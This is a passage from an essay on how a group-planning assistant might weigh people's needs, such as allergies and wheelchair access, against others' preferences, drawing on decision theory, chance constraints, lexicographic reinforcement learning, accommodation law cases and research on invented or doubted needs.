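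Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, reply that a believer in absolute priorities can also use ordinary expected utility, by capping the total value of the lesser good. In Martin Smith's illustration, one headache has a value of −1, two have a total value of −1½, three have −1¾, and so on towards −2. If a death has a value of −2, no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Yet a small chance of a death can be less bad than one headache, because every value is finite.

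The dinner already has such a ceiling, 60 points. With W at 100,000, no set of ratings can justify a plan that is certain to make Ben ill, or one that increases his risk by more than 0.0006. Ratings can still outweigh smaller increases. The assistant therefore gives Ben's need absolute priority over ratings when the facts are certain, but still sends the group to the Terrace.

The ceiling has drawbacks in larger groups and over time. Martin Smith objects that it values different people's wellbeing differently, since the hundredth headache adds almost nothing although it hurts as much as the first. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) describes a problem with repeated choices. A donor can give $1,000 to a charity with a 1% chance of saving a life or to one that will certainly cure headaches. A life is worth 10 units, so a 1% chance of saving one is worth 0.1. The headache cures are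 worth about 5, so she chooses them. Then she receives another $1,000. If the earlier cures count toward the ceiling, further cures are worth only about 0.001 and she should try to save the life, but if they don't count, she should cure more headaches.

Neither policy is attractive. If every choice starts afresh, giving a sum in monthly instalments is worth more than giving it all at once, which is absurd. If the past always counts, curing a headache today may be worth less because strangers cured headaches a century ago. For a group that dines together every week, the assistant would have to decide whether last month's pleasant evenings count against the allowance for pleasure. Lee-Stronach considers a more promising idea from Seth Lazar, that a second benefit to the same people has a weaker claim if it leaves the same person waiting again. On that view, the friends' enjoyment should count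 for less if Ben has already run a slightly higher risk for it several times.

Martin Smith prefers to keep the order lexical and ignore tiny risks. He gives each outcome a list of values, with deaths first and headaches second, and compares expected values in that order. This works better than giving a death infinite weight, which would score a medicine with a 20% chance of killing the patient the same as one with a chance of one in a hundred million, because any fraction of infinity is infinite. Smith's method picks the safer medicine. But it would also forbid driving to the pharmacy for a friend's headache tablets, unless the driver may ignore the tiny risk of a fatal accident.

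Whether a risk seems small enough to ignore can depend on how the planner describes it. Ben might react to the frying oil, the sauce or the dessert, each with a chance of 0.0004. An assistant that ignores any risk under 0.0005 would ignore all three, although their combined chance is about 0.0012. The assistant should therefore add up every route to the same harm before comparing the total with a threshold.

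Smith's remedy is to ask instead how much explanation the bad outcome would need. If a kitchen cooks with peanuts all day, a trace in Ben's meal needs no special explanation, however rare such traces are. If the kitchen never stocks peanuts, a trace means that somebody must have mislabelled a delivery or broken a rule. Smith would let a planner disregard only risks of the second sort, and counting sauces and desserts as separate risks would not change which sort they are. The test is useful because staff can apply it more reliably than they can estimate a probability. It is also strict enough to stop anyone from ignoring a single poisoned pill among ten million, since picking that pill would need no more explanation than picking any other.

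### Chance constraints

Engineers and operations researchers usually set a tolerance and move on. A *chance constraint* requires a plan to meet a need with at least a stated probability:

P(plan x meets the need) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the tolerated chance of failure. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed the method in the 1950s, and heating-oil production was an early application. If ε is 0.001, the Terrace and the Diner both pass, and the friends go to the Terrace. A kitchen with a risk of 0.02 fails, however good its food is. Different needs can have different tolerances. Ana might accept a 1% chance that a lift is out of order if the group can move elsewhere, whereas Ben would want a much smaller chance of a reaction.

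Under the compromise, the risk of failure accumulates over repeated meals. If each meal has a failure chance of ε and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in m meals is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ.

| Tolerance per meal | 52 weekly dinners | 365 daily meals | Ten years of daily meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 31% | 97% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 3.6% | 31% |
| 0.00001 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 3.6% |

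A risk of violating someone's needs that seems low enough for one dinner is too high for an assistant that plans all the meals in a shared house, because the risk accumulates. To keep the yearly risk at 1%, the risk at each daily meal would have to be about 1 in 36,000.

The assistant could give Ben a yearly budget of risk and deduct from it each time he eats, so that he could take a larger risk for a birthday dinner than for a Tuesday lunch. Tarsney objects to "moral risk budgets" because past risks alone could give two people different permissions when they face the same choice. The objection has some force here. If the budget ran out in November, the assistant would refuse a restaurant it had accepted in the spring, even though Ben's earlier meals hadn't made eating there more dangerous.

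But judging every meal separately is worse. Tarsney calculates that 1,000 independent actions, each with a 1% chance of killing an innocent person, make at least one death almost certain. It is sensible to set the tolerance per meal in advance, based on the total risk Ben will accept over a year, and revise it if his plans change. A chance constraint also has the usual sharp cutoff, so a risk of 0.00101 fails and one of 0.00099 passes. The assistant should therefore show Ben the options that narrowly fail instead of silently deleting them.

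### Lexicographic methods in AI

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to earn a reward, normally a single number. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used several rewards in order of importance. Starting with all possible *policies* (rules for what to do in each situation), their definition works through the rewards in turn:

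1. Find the best achievable result on the most important reward.
2. Keep every policy that comes within a chosen slack of it.
3. Among those, do the same for the next reward, and continue to the end of the list.

The Diner has the lowest risk for Ben, 0.0009, so a slack of 0.0005 keeps any restaurant with a risk of up to 0.0014, and the Terrace wins on ratings. The slack prevents the most absurd sacrifices, but the limit it sets depends on the safest option available. If the safest kitchen in town has a risk of 0.2, one with 0.2005 stays in too, and the assistant will still choose between two dangerous places. If a dreadful café opens with a risk of 0.0003, the limit drops to 0.0008, which eliminates both the Terrace and the Diner and sends everybody to the café. A chance constraint avoids both results because its limit is fixed, though it may leave no restaurant at all.

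Training software to follow such an order has proved difficult. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe the few earlier methods as rules of thumb without guarantees, some of which never reached their goal. The usual mathematics relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a step from its immediate reward and the value of the situation it leads to, but this equation doesn't apply to these lexicographic tasks. Ben's yearly budget gives an idea of why, because whether tonight's restaurant is acceptable depends on the risk he has already taken as well as on tonight's menu. Tercan and Prabhu propose repairs and a new algorithm, which they demonstrate on benchmark problems.

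A restaurant assistant can apply its priority order by sorting a list, so it seldom needs to learn that order by trial and error. Group recommenders have begun to do something similar. *A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups* (Mokhtari and Smits, 2026) builds a shortlist by applying least misery to the members whose choices don't change in a group, then ranks it by the average for the other members.

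The system learns two profiles of each person, one from what they choose alone and one from what they choose in groups. It then measures how far the profiles differ and how varied the group choices are. *Constant* members choose similar things in both settings, and they come first. *Adaptable* members change their choices with the group and choose many different things, so they only help to rank the shortlist. *Dual* members choose differently in groups but always the same sort of thing, and they come first only if nobody in the group is constant. Mokhtari and Smits reason that averaging lets flexible people override inflexible ones, even though flexible people can accept the result more easily. Their example is a family choosing a film, where the children's wishes usually prevail.

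On the largest simulated data set of film choices, the system placed a suitable film in its top 20 for 88% of groups it hadn't seen before, compared with 79% for averaging. For groups it had already seen, it managed this 79% of the time, compared with 83% for a rival that learns each group's habits. The simulated members differed in how flexible they were, but none had a need.

Inflexibility is a poor indicator of need. Ana would probably count as constant, because she chooses step-free places both alone and with friends. So would Guest 6, if he always insists on quiet rooms. Ben might not. If he goes along to all kinds of restaurants and orders only a drink, he looks like an easy-going person with broad tastes, and the system would just average his preferences with the others'. With Ana as the only constant member and a shortlist of two, the candidates would be the Noodle bar and the Bistro.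 The Noodle bar has the higher average among the other members, but Ben can't safely eat there.

A developer could keep the two stages and put Ana and Ben first because they have needs. A shortlist of two would contain the Bistro and the Canteen, and the other four would choose the Bistro. A shortlist of three would also have to include the Loft or the Noodle bar, and the four would choose that instead. The shortlist should therefore have no fixed length, and if any places meet both needs, it should contain only those.

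## Rights and the model of accommodation law

In every encoding so far, a developer decides in advance how much a need counts, and Ana has no say once the assistant starts to plan. She can't release her friends from the constraint for one evening, and if the assistant books the Loft despite her need, she can't make anybody explain the decision or correct it. A right would give her these powers. Philosophers have worked out what rights are in general, and lawyers have argued for more than fifty years over a similar right, that of disabled or religious people to have an employer, school or business change its arrangements so that they can take part.

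### What a right adds to a constraint

The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. One is a *claim*, which corresponds to somebody else's duty. If Ana has a claim to a step-free restaurant, whoever books the table has a duty to her to find one. Another is a *power* to change people's duties, for example by waiving a claim. A hard constraint works like a duty that the assistant owes to nobody in particular, so nobody can release the assistant from it.

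Philosophers disagree about which element of a right is essential. H. L. A. Hart held that to have a right is to control another person's duty, including by waiving it. Joseph Raz held that a person has a right when some interest of theirs is reason enough to put others under a duty. A toddler with a peanut allergy can't waive anything, so it is hard to see what right she has on Hart's view, but she plainly has one on Raz's. An assistant that plans for families can draw on both views by letting adults waive their own claims and treating a small child's safety as fixed.

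Letting people waive a need is useful because needs depend on the occasion. Ben might eat at home and come to the Noodle bar only for the company, but a filter on peanuts would rule the place out anyway. However, a waiver given under pressure means little. If the assistant asks Ana in front of the other five whether she would mind the Loft just this once, she has to choose between missing the evening and being the person who spoiled it. The assistant should ask her privately, if it asks at all, and her answer should cover only that evening.

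In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described rights as *side constraints* on what people may do, rather than as goals. Suppose three other clubs, each with a member who uses a wheelchair, dine at the Loft every month, and the owner promises to install a lift if Ana's friends eat there tonight. Excluding Ana once would then prevent three exclusions every month. A planner whose goal is to minimise exclusions would book the Loft, but one who treats Ana's right as a side constraint would not, because excluding her is forbidden even to prevent more exclusions. Nozick's reason was that nobody may use a person for other people's benefit without her consent.

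Consent matters because Ana might be delighted to miss one dinner in exchange for a lift. If she has a right, the planner can ask her. A planner that used a filter would reject the owner's offer without telling her, and one that counted exclusions would accept it without telling her.

Nozick left open whether side constraints hold even when breaking one would avert a catastrophe. He would also have denied that Ana has this right. He thought basic rights protect people from interference and don't entitle them to help, and friends who eat upstairs aren't interfering with her. A developer can adopt his view that rights are constraints and still disagree with him about which rights people have.

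### Sen's paradox

Amartya Sen, who proposed leximin, also proved in 1970 that even very small rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. His example concerned who should read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the same conflict can arise when a group chooses dinner.

The Bistro has one portion of tripe left. Guest 3 finds tripe disgusting and would like nobody to eat it, but he would rather eat it himself than watch Guest 4 enjoy it. Guest 4 loves tripe and hates waste, but she would most like Guest 3 to eat it and broaden his tastes.

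| Outcome | Guest 3's ranking | Guest 4's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Guest 3 eats it | 2nd | 1st |
| Guest 4 eats it | 3rd | 2nd |
| Nobody eats it | 1st | 3rd |

Suppose each of them has the right to decide what is on his or her own plate.

1. "Guest 3 eats it" and "nobody eats it" differ only in what is on Guest 3's plate, so his preference decides. Nobody eating it is better.
2. "Guest 4 eats it" and "nobody eats it" differ only in what is on Guest 4's plate, so hers decides. Guest 4 eating it is better.
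3. Both of them prefer "Guest 3 eats it" to "Guest 4 eats it", so that should be better too.

Each outcome now loses to another, so an assistant that follows all three steps can't choose. Sen's theorem is that no rule for ranking outcomes can respect two people's rights of this kind, respect every unanimous preference, and still give an answer whatever people want.

One reply is that the rights holders can trade. Guest 3 could offer to eat the tripe if Guest 4 gives up her claim to it, and both would be happier than if she ate it. Allan Gibbard developed a version of this idea in 1974, in which people may waive a right when using it would leave them no better off. Sen answered that somebody would have to make sure Guest 3 ate the tripe, and that such enforcement would do little for liberty. He also doubted that people would always want such a deal, since Guest 4 can wish that Guest 3 ate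 differently and still think that what he eats is up to him.

Nozick's reply suits software better. He argued that rights limit the outcomes a group can choose from rather than rank them. People exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and the group chooses among what is left. Guest 3 declines the tripe and Guest 4 eats it. Both would have preferred the reverse, but no cycle arises. An assistant does much the same when it filters options before adding up ratings, provided that it also ignores people's preferences about what others eat.

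Ana's claim to a step-free entrance goes beyond a right to choose one's own food, because it restricts where all six friends can eat. A claim that can burden other people probably needs a limit, and accommodation law has had to define one.

### From a request to a decision

An *accommodation* is a change to a rule, place or schedule that lets a particular person take part. The procedure for arranging one varies between countries, but the American version for employees is typical. A deaf employee's company might, for example, be planning a day of workshops.

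1. **She asks.** She doesn't have to name a law or use any special words.
2. **The company considers her case.** It has to find out what she can't follow as things stand, and can't rely on what it believes about deaf people in general. It may sometimes ask for medical evidence.
3. **They talk.** American lawyers call this the *interactive process*. She might explain that automatic captions are too slow for a discussion, and the company might explain that it can get an interpreter only in the afternoon.
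4. **The company makes a change that works.** If an interpreter and a skilled live captioner would both let her take part, it can choose the cheaper one. It can't choose one that leaves her unable to follow.
5. **If it refuses, it has to justify the refusal.** An employer must prove *undue hardship*, which means roughly that the change would be too difficult or expensive for it.

Businesses and public bodies can also refuse a change that would *fundamentally alter* what they offer. The golfer Casey Martin had a circulatory disorder that made walking painful and dangerous, and the PGA Tour refused to let him use a cart between holes. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that he could use one, because walking isn't essential to golf. The Tour could have refused to make the hole twice as wide for him, because that would have changed the game fundamentally.

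The employee also has a burden of proof. In a Supreme Court opinion, O'Connor (2002) explained that the employee must first show that the change seems reasonable in ordinary cases. The employer must then show special circumstances that make it an undue hardship in that particular case.

A group assistant could follow most of these steps in a few minutes. The conversation matters most because it shows what would meet the need, such as a level side door for Ana.

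### Three versions of the duty

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects people who can do the essential parts of a job with or without an accommodation, as Juffras (2002) explains in *Employment Law Decisions from the United States Supreme Court's 2001-2002 Term*. The act's examples of accommodations, listed by HR Dive, include restructuring a job and modifying equipment, a schedule or a policy. Undue hardship means "significant difficulty or expense", which depends on the accommodation's cost and the employer's size and resources. Other parts of the act cover public bodies and businesses that serve the public.

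The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) uses similar terms. Article 2 defines a reasonable accommodation as a necessary and appropriate change, in a particular case, that doesn't impose a disproportionate or undue burden. It also counts denying such a change as discrimination. A refusal without good grounds therefore wrongs the person who asked, rather than just missing an accessibility target. Article 5 requires governments to take steps to ensure that people get these accommodations. Britain has ratified the convention, but the United States has only signed it.

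Britain's Equality Act 2010 goes further in one respect. When a company's usual practice puts disabled people at a disadvantage that is more than minor or trivial, the company must take reasonable steps to avoid it. Companies that serve the public owe this duty to disabled people generally, so lawyers call it *anticipatory*. A bus company has to plan for wheelchair users before one of them arrives at the stop. An official code of practice, quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *FirstGroup Plc v Paulley* (2017), lists factors that bear on what is reasonable:

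- whether the step would work and is practicable;
- what it would cost and how much disruption it would cause;
- how much money the company has, how much it has already spent on adjustments, and whether it can get outside help.

An assistant with an anticipatory duty would ask everyone about access and food in its first message, or favour step-free places by default. Ana would then not have to object to a plan her friends already liked. Nobody can anticipate every need, though, so the assistant would still have to respond to requests.

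### A mailroom, a Sunday shift and a pushchair

When the company pays for an interpreter, nobody else at the workshops loses much. A group assistant faces harder cases, in which accommodating one person takes something from the others. Three court decisions addressed this problem, and they differed in how they treated the others' interests.

Robert Barnett injured his back handling cargo for US Airways and moved to a job in the mailroom. The airline let employees bid for such jobs in order of seniority, and more senior colleagues planned to bid for his. He asked the airline to make an exception and let him stay. It refused, and he lost the job.

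In *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that seniority would normally prevail over a requested accommodation, but that a disabled employee could still present "evidence of special circumstances" (Education Week, 2002). For example, an employer might change its seniority rules so often, or allow so many exceptions, that employees couldn't count on them. Two of the dissenters thought that the Americans with Disabilities Act never requires an exception to a seniority system, and the other two thought that it gives such systems no special protection.

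O'Connor joined the majority only to avoid a stalemate. She would have asked whether the seniority rules gave anyone a legal right to the job. The airline's handbook said they didn't and that the airline could change them at any time. Under her test, the mailroom job was vacant and Barnett's request was reasonable. But the majority sent the case back to the lower courts so he could try to prove special circumstances, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Seniority Trumps the Needs of Disabled Employees*.

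The decision didn't settle which other expectations of co-workers deserve the same respect. The National Council on Disability (2003) stressed that the case involved no union contract, and warned that lower courts could extend its reasoning to any accommodation that affects fellow employees. The Court did reject the objection that a change is automatically unreasonable if it lets one worker break a rule that binds the others. HR Dive repeats this point in its account of a later appeal.

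For a group assistant, *Barnett* suggests a distinction between what people were counting on and what they would merely like. A nurse who has booked a holiday around a published rota has a stronger objection to changing it than a colleague who just prefers Tuesdays. Like that colleague, the four guests who like the Loft's food have only a preference.

Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian, believed that Sunday was for worship and rest. When he joined the US Postal Service in 2012, his job generally didn't involve Sundays, but the service later agreed to deliver parcels for Amazon on Sundays. He moved to a Pennsylvania station with seven employees, and in 2017 Sunday deliveries began there too. Colleagues covered for him, including the postmaster, who didn't normally deliver mail. The service kept disciplining him, and he resigned in 2019.

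Employers must accommodate religious practice under a different law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Many courts had read a line in a 1977 decision to mean that employers could refuse any accommodation with more than a trivial cost. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). To refuse an accommodation, an employer must now show that it would bring substantial increased costs in relation to its particular business. A cost that is substantial for a family bakery may not be substantial for the Postal Service, the employer in *Groff*, which has more than 600,000 employees.

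The justices also held that effects on co-workers matter only if they go on to affect the conduct of the business. Dislike of a religion, or of the idea of accommodating it, doesn't count. An employer that finds one solution too hard, such as forcing others to work overtime, must also consider alternatives, such as voluntary shift swaps.

Suppose all seven employees at Groff's station, including the postmaster, had taken turns at one Sunday shift a week. Each would have worked about 7.4 Sundays a year. Without Groff, each of the other six would have worked about 8.7, roughly one more. That hardly seems a substantial burden on the Postal Service, but it is a real loss to six people, and more than an annoyance to somebody who sees his children only on Sundays. OnLabor notes that Groff's colleagues wanted a day of rest too, and calls the Court's test "fairly murky". Justices Sonia Sotomayor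 and Ketanji Brown Jackson added that hardship to employees can be enough by itself, if it is hardship in the conduct of the business. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether Groff should win.

In February 2012, Doug Paulley tried to board a bus at Wetherby, in the north of England, on his way to meet his parents for lunch. A woman with a sleeping child in a pushchair was in the wheelchair space. The driver asked her to fold the pushchair and move. She said it didn't fold and stayed where she was. Paulley offered to fold his wheelchair and use an ordinary seat, but the driver couldn't secure the wheelchair safely on a winding route. Paulley waited 20 minutes for the next bus, missed his train and arrived an hour late.

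The bus company, FirstGroup, told its drivers to ask passengers to move and to do nothing more if they refused. A trial judge found that FirstGroup should have required passengers to move, or to get off if necessary, and awarded Paulley £5,500. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court took a position between the two.

The court rejected an absolute rule because the person in the wheelchair space may have a need too. She might be disabled herself (nine in ten disabled people don't use a wheelchair), or frail, or unsafe if the driver put her off at an unfamiliar stop. But the court also held that a polite request isn't enough. If the driver thinks a refusal is unreasonable, he should consider going further, for instance by telling the passenger to move or keeping the bus at the stop for a few minutes. Purchase (2017), in *Case Comment*, reads the decision as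 requiring drivers to assess whether a passenger can reasonably be expected to move, and to press her if so.

Paulley got no damages. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, four of the seven justices thought nobody had established whether a firmer driver would have made any difference. The other three would have restored the award. Under the decision, a wheelchair user can still be left at the stop if the passenger refuses to move for long enough. One of the justices, Lord Toulson, called for Parliament to look at the law again.

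A driver has to judge a stranger's reasons in seconds while other passengers wait, but a group assistant has more time and can ask in private. If Guest 6 objects to the Bistro, the assistant can ask whether he dislikes the music or can't bear loud rooms. It can also delay the booking until he answers, just as the driver could have waited.

### A strong presumption with a limit

Accommodation law creates a strong presumption in favor of meeting needs, but it doesn't give anyone a veto. The table compares it with the earlier encodings, assuming the assistant uses them without further safeguards.

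| Encoding | The others would enjoy another plan more | Meeting the need is ruinously expensive | The person agrees to go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Finite penalty | Can outweigh the need | Can outweigh the need | Irrelevant |
| Lexical priority | Only breaks ties | Only breaks ties | Irrelevant |
| Duty to accommodate | Rarely a defence | A defence, if the provider proves it | Normally settles the matter |

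Suppose the six diners are colleagues and their employer is paying. The Bistro costs $35 a head, $5 more than planned, so a meal there costs an extra $30. That is 0.15% of a $20,000 events budget, and no court would call it an undue hardship. For a charity with $150 a year to spend on events, it is a fifth of the budget, and the charity might reasonably look for something cheaper. The staff gave the Loft 6 more points, but that doesn't matter in either case, because their disappointment isn't a hardship for the employer unless it disrupts the work.

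This arrangement avoids several problems with the other encodings. Adding fifty people who love the Loft doesn't weaken Ana's claim, as it would under a fixed penalty. The employer also doesn't have to fly everyone to another city because the only suitable restaurant is there, as a strict filter might require. But somebody has to judge each case, and two careful people can reach different answers, so a developer can't test for "undue hardship" the way he can test for a step.

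### Cost-benefit analysis under another name?

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, argued in *Vande Zande v. Wisconsin Department of Administration* (1995) that the duty to accommodate had to involve comparing costs with benefits. Lori Vande Zande, who was paralysed from the waist down, worked in an office where the kitchenette sink was too high for her to use from a wheelchair. Lowering it would have cost about $150. She also asked to work full time from home while she recovered from pressure ulcers.

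Posner's court ruled against her on both requests. She could wash her cup in the bathroom, so the state didn't have to pay even a modest sum to give her exactly what her colleagues had. In Posner's view, an employee has to show that a change would work and that its cost is proportionate to its benefit. The employer can still defend itself by proving that the cost is excessive relative to either the benefit or the employer's finances. Without such a comparison, he argued, a company might have to spend enormous sums on a tiny improvement.

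If he is right, a duty to accommodate gives a need heavy weight and adds a procedure. One reply is that the definition of undue hardship in the Americans with Disabilities Act refers to the cost of the change and the employer's size, finances and type of business, but not to how much the employee would gain. A test based on the employer's means can give a different result from a comparison of costs and benefits, as two imaginary requests for a $10,000 ramp show.

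| Provider | Yearly revenue | Value of the ramp to its users | If benefits must exceed the cost | If the cost must be affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain | $50 million | $6,000 | Refuse | Build it |
| Small café | $80,000 | $20,000 | Build it | Probably refuse |

The hotel chain would spend 0.02% of its revenue on the ramp, and the café would spend 12.5%. Under Posner's test, both could refuse, because either kind of excess is a defence.

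The UN committee that monitors the disability convention also disagrees with Posner. In 2018 it said that "reasonable" describes whether an accommodation is relevant, appropriate and effective for the person, and that cost is considered only at the next stage, when the provider tries to show a disproportionate burden. The US Supreme Court has been closer to Posner. In *Barnett* it held that an accommodation can be effective for the employee and still be unreasonable because of its effect on others.

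Posner is probably right that judges weigh things. "Disproportionate" has to mean out of proportion to something, and a judge who calls one cost significant and another minor is comparing them. But this weighing differs from adding up ratings. The provider has to prove its costs, not just assert them, and it can't count its employees' hostility to the person's religion or to the accommodation. The total also doesn't grow with the number of people who would mildly prefer something else, as it did in the sum that sent Ana's friends to the Loft, where this was the main fault.

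### Whom the law binds

These laws apply to employers, schools, public bodies and businesses that serve the public, with exceptions for some small organisations. The employment part of the American act covers only employers with at least 15 employees. The laws don't apply to six friends planning dinner, so Ana has no legal claim against Guest 3 for suggesting the Loft, although the Loft may have a duty to improve its access.

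Using an assistant doesn't change who owes the duty to accommodate. If a company's software books the staff party in an upstairs room that an employee can't reach, the company has still failed to accommodate that employee, and blaming the software is unlikely to help. The software supplier's position is less clear. It may owe its customers a product they can use, but it is hard to argue that this makes it responsible for the stairs at a restaurant somebody else chose.

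The same assistant may plan a team lunch, where the law applies, and a birthday dinner among friends, where it doesn't. It would be simpler for a developer to apply the legal procedure to both than to write two sets of rules. A group of friends has no provider with a budget and nobody who must justify a refusal, so the assistant would have to give someone the job of justifying one. It could ask whoever prefers the Loft to say what is wrong with the Bistro. The group should take "It's two hours away" seriously as an answer, but not "the food is a bit better upstairs."

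### Telework and the problem of delay

A right also depends on how quickly its holder can enforce it. In the United States, disputes over working from home have tested this since the Trump administration ordered federal employees back to the office. The order exempted people with qualifying disability accommodations, but disabled employees at several agencies say they have had to return, as Newhouse (2026) reports in *Some disabled veterans say losing telework accommodations is making it harder*. In July 2026 the Interior Department decided to review every telework accommodation its agencies had granted, according to *Interior to reassess all telework disability accommodations* (Stevenson and Richards, 2026).

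Many agencies now examine telework requests more strictly, and Newhouse's *Lawsuit claims DOJ is retaliating against employees with disabilities who request telework* (2026) describes one of the resulting lawsuits. Newhouse's *Another lawsuit alleges DOJ is illegally rejecting telework requests from employees* (2026) describes a further suit against the Justice Department, in which some employees say that losing telework forced them to take leave and made their health worse. These are allegations, and an agency can have good reasons to want people in the office. But Posner himself expected technology to make working from home easier to justify, and it is harder to call the request extraordinary when many of these employees worked that way for years.

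A union's case against the Treasury and the health department is about delayed or unanswered telework requests. Some employees had waited more than a year for any reply, and others no longer needed to work from home by the time the agency responded, according to Newhouse's *Union accuses Treasury and HHS of neglecting telework requests from employees* (2026). An agency that never answers a request has in practice refused it, without having to prove any hardship.

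Discussing a request can also protect the party that refuses it. The Interior Department defeated one employee's telework accommodation claim by continuing to discuss the request (Santiago, 2026, *Interior Department defeats telework accommodation claim by keeping the conversation going*). A new supervisor approved the same request a few months later. Courts should give some credit for careful discussion, but the employee's need presumably didn't change with the supervisor. In another case, a woman who had worked for the Navy for 26 years lost her telework after shoulder surgery, and in November a court let her claims continue (Santiago, 2026, *Navy worker keeps retaliation and telework fight alive after court ruling*).

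Private employers can be just as slow to comply. In September, the federal agency that enforces these laws at work sued two companies that run call centres in Las Vegas. Romero (2026), in *Las Vegas call center denied every disability accommodation request for years*, describes the complaint, which remains unproven. A worker with muscular dystrophy allegedly asked for three or four breaks of two to three minutes in each shift, at most 12 minutes a day, to stretch when her muscles seized up. Supervisors allegedly told her that this would show "preferential treatment". She lost her job in February 2019, more than seven years before the government filed its case.

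Paulley's case took almost five years and brought him no damages. In all these disputes, the existing arrangement stayed in place while the person with the need waited, so delay favoured whoever refused. A hard constraint reverses this default, because no plan can go ahead until it meets the need. A group assistant could combine the reversed default with the right to a justification. If Ana objected to the Loft at noon, and nobody had given a good reason against the Bistro by six o'clock, the assistant would book the Bistro.

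## Who decides what counts as a need

An assistant that protects needs has to find out what those needs are. Usually it can only ask the person concerned, since nobody else knows, for example, how that person reacts to peanuts. But the more firmly the assistant protects whatever people call a need, the more they stand to gain by describing a preference as one.

### What a false claim is worth

Guest 6 lives next door to the Canteen. His ratings cover only the food, not the half-hour journey he would save by eating there, which is worth 2 points to him. With the journey included, the Canteen is worth 7 points to him and the Bistro 6. If he honestly adds the 2 points to his rating, the Canteen's total rises from 30 to 32, but the Bistro still wins with 38.

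Instead, Guest 6 says that he needs to eat within five minutes' walk of home. Only the Canteen is that close, so the assistant rules out the Bistro, and the total of the original ratings falls from 38 to 30. Guest 6 gains 1 point once he counts the journey. Ana and Ben lose 2 points each, and the other three lose 1 each.

Guest 6 could have got the same result by rating the Bistro 0 and the Canteen 10, which would put the Canteen ahead by 35 to 32. But that fails in a larger group, because each extra guest who rates the Bistro a point above the Canteen adds a point to the Bistro's lead. With ten or more people at dinner, he can't overcome that lead by exaggerating his ratings. An invented need works in a group of any size, for the same reason that Ana's real one does.

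No developer can entirely remove the temptation to misreport. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule can pick any of three or more options, works for any set of preferences, and doesn't just follow one person's wishes, someone will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. Inventing needs also invites retaliation. If Guest 5 realizes that another guest's need is invented and responds by claiming to need a tablecloth, which only the Bistro provides, no restaurant will meet all the needs the six friends have stated.

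### False claims, suspicion and silence

Good evidence on how often people invent needs is scarce, because successful lies go undetected. Parking permits for disabled drivers provide some of the best figures. Dorfman (2020), in *[Un]Usual Suspects*, collected the results of inspections of about 29,000 vehicles in California between April 2017 and April 2018. On average, 11% of the permits checked each month were being misused. Inspectors went to busy places that the public had complained about, so the rate elsewhere may be lower. They were looking for people who used a relative's permit or an invalid one, and Dorfman found no data on how many drivers had obtained a permit by faking a disability.

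Dorfman's *Fear of the Disability Con* describes a 2016 survey of 1,085 Americans in which 58% of the disabled respondents said they had felt that others doubted their disability. Respondents also saw a photograph of a woman getting up from her wheelchair to reach vegetables in a supermarket. Almost half thought she was at most moderately likely to be disabled, although many wheelchair users can stand.

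Dorfman asked 2,103 people to imagine a young man leaving his car, with a permit on display, in a disabled space. The man either dragged one leg or walked normally, and the car park was either full or nearly empty. People were about a point more suspicious, on a five-point scale, of the man who walked normally. Whether the car park was full made no significant difference, though one might expect people to be most suspicious when somebody else's claim leaves them worse off.

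If diners think the same way, Ana's friends will readily accept her request because they can see the wheelchair. The friend with chronic fatigue may meet more doubt even if her request burdens the group less, and finding more restaurants won't help her. She also can't assume that people who know her will be more trusting. In Dorfman's survey, people without a disability who had a disabled friend or relative were slightly more suspicious of disability claims than those who had none. They may pay more attention to who uses accommodations, or want to protect those accommodations for the person they know.

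Some people respond to suspicion by going without accommodations they need. One of Dorfman's respondents was bald and barely able to move during chemotherapy, but stopped using a parking permit because strangers were so cruel about it. A worker quoted in Australian Disability Network's *Getting Workplace Adjustments out of the "too hard basket"* (2024) preferred to manage without adjustments for fear of being seen as "a 'problem' from the start". These accounts explain why some people keep quiet, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many do, at work or among friends.

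An assistant's own records won't fill that gap. If Guest 6 invents a need, the log contains his claim, and someone may later find out it was false. But if Ben orders only a drink and doesn't mention his need, the log shows a dinner without complaints. A developer who studies the logs will therefore tend to notice invented needs but not unstated ones.

### Disney's queues

Disney has tried to handle both errors at its theme parks for more than a decade. Until 2013, a disabled visitor could get a card that let the whole party enter rides by another entrance, often with little waiting. Newspapers then reported that wealthy families were hiring disabled people as guides to skip the queues. In October 2013, Disney replaced the card with the Disability Access Service, which gave visitors a time to come back instead of immediate entry, so they still had to wait but could do so somewhere else.

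This change was clever because people have little reason to lie to get a pass that saves little time. But it also made the pass less useful to some of the people who needed it. Autistic visitors and their families sued Disney, and in 2018 a federal appeals court accepted evidence that some of the visitors couldn't switch between activities outside a strict routine without a meltdown. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether giving them faster access would fundamentally alter the parks. Disney won there in 2020 and again on appeal in 2022.

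Disney had never established the extent of the abuse. According to Dorfman, its court papers contained only anecdotes, and a manager testified that the hired guides were "impossible to formally study". The manager thought visitors who made up needs to get passes for themselves were a bigger problem. Dorfman concludes that bad publicity worried Disney more than the abuse did, and that it could have tolerated some cheating for the sake of its disabled visitors.

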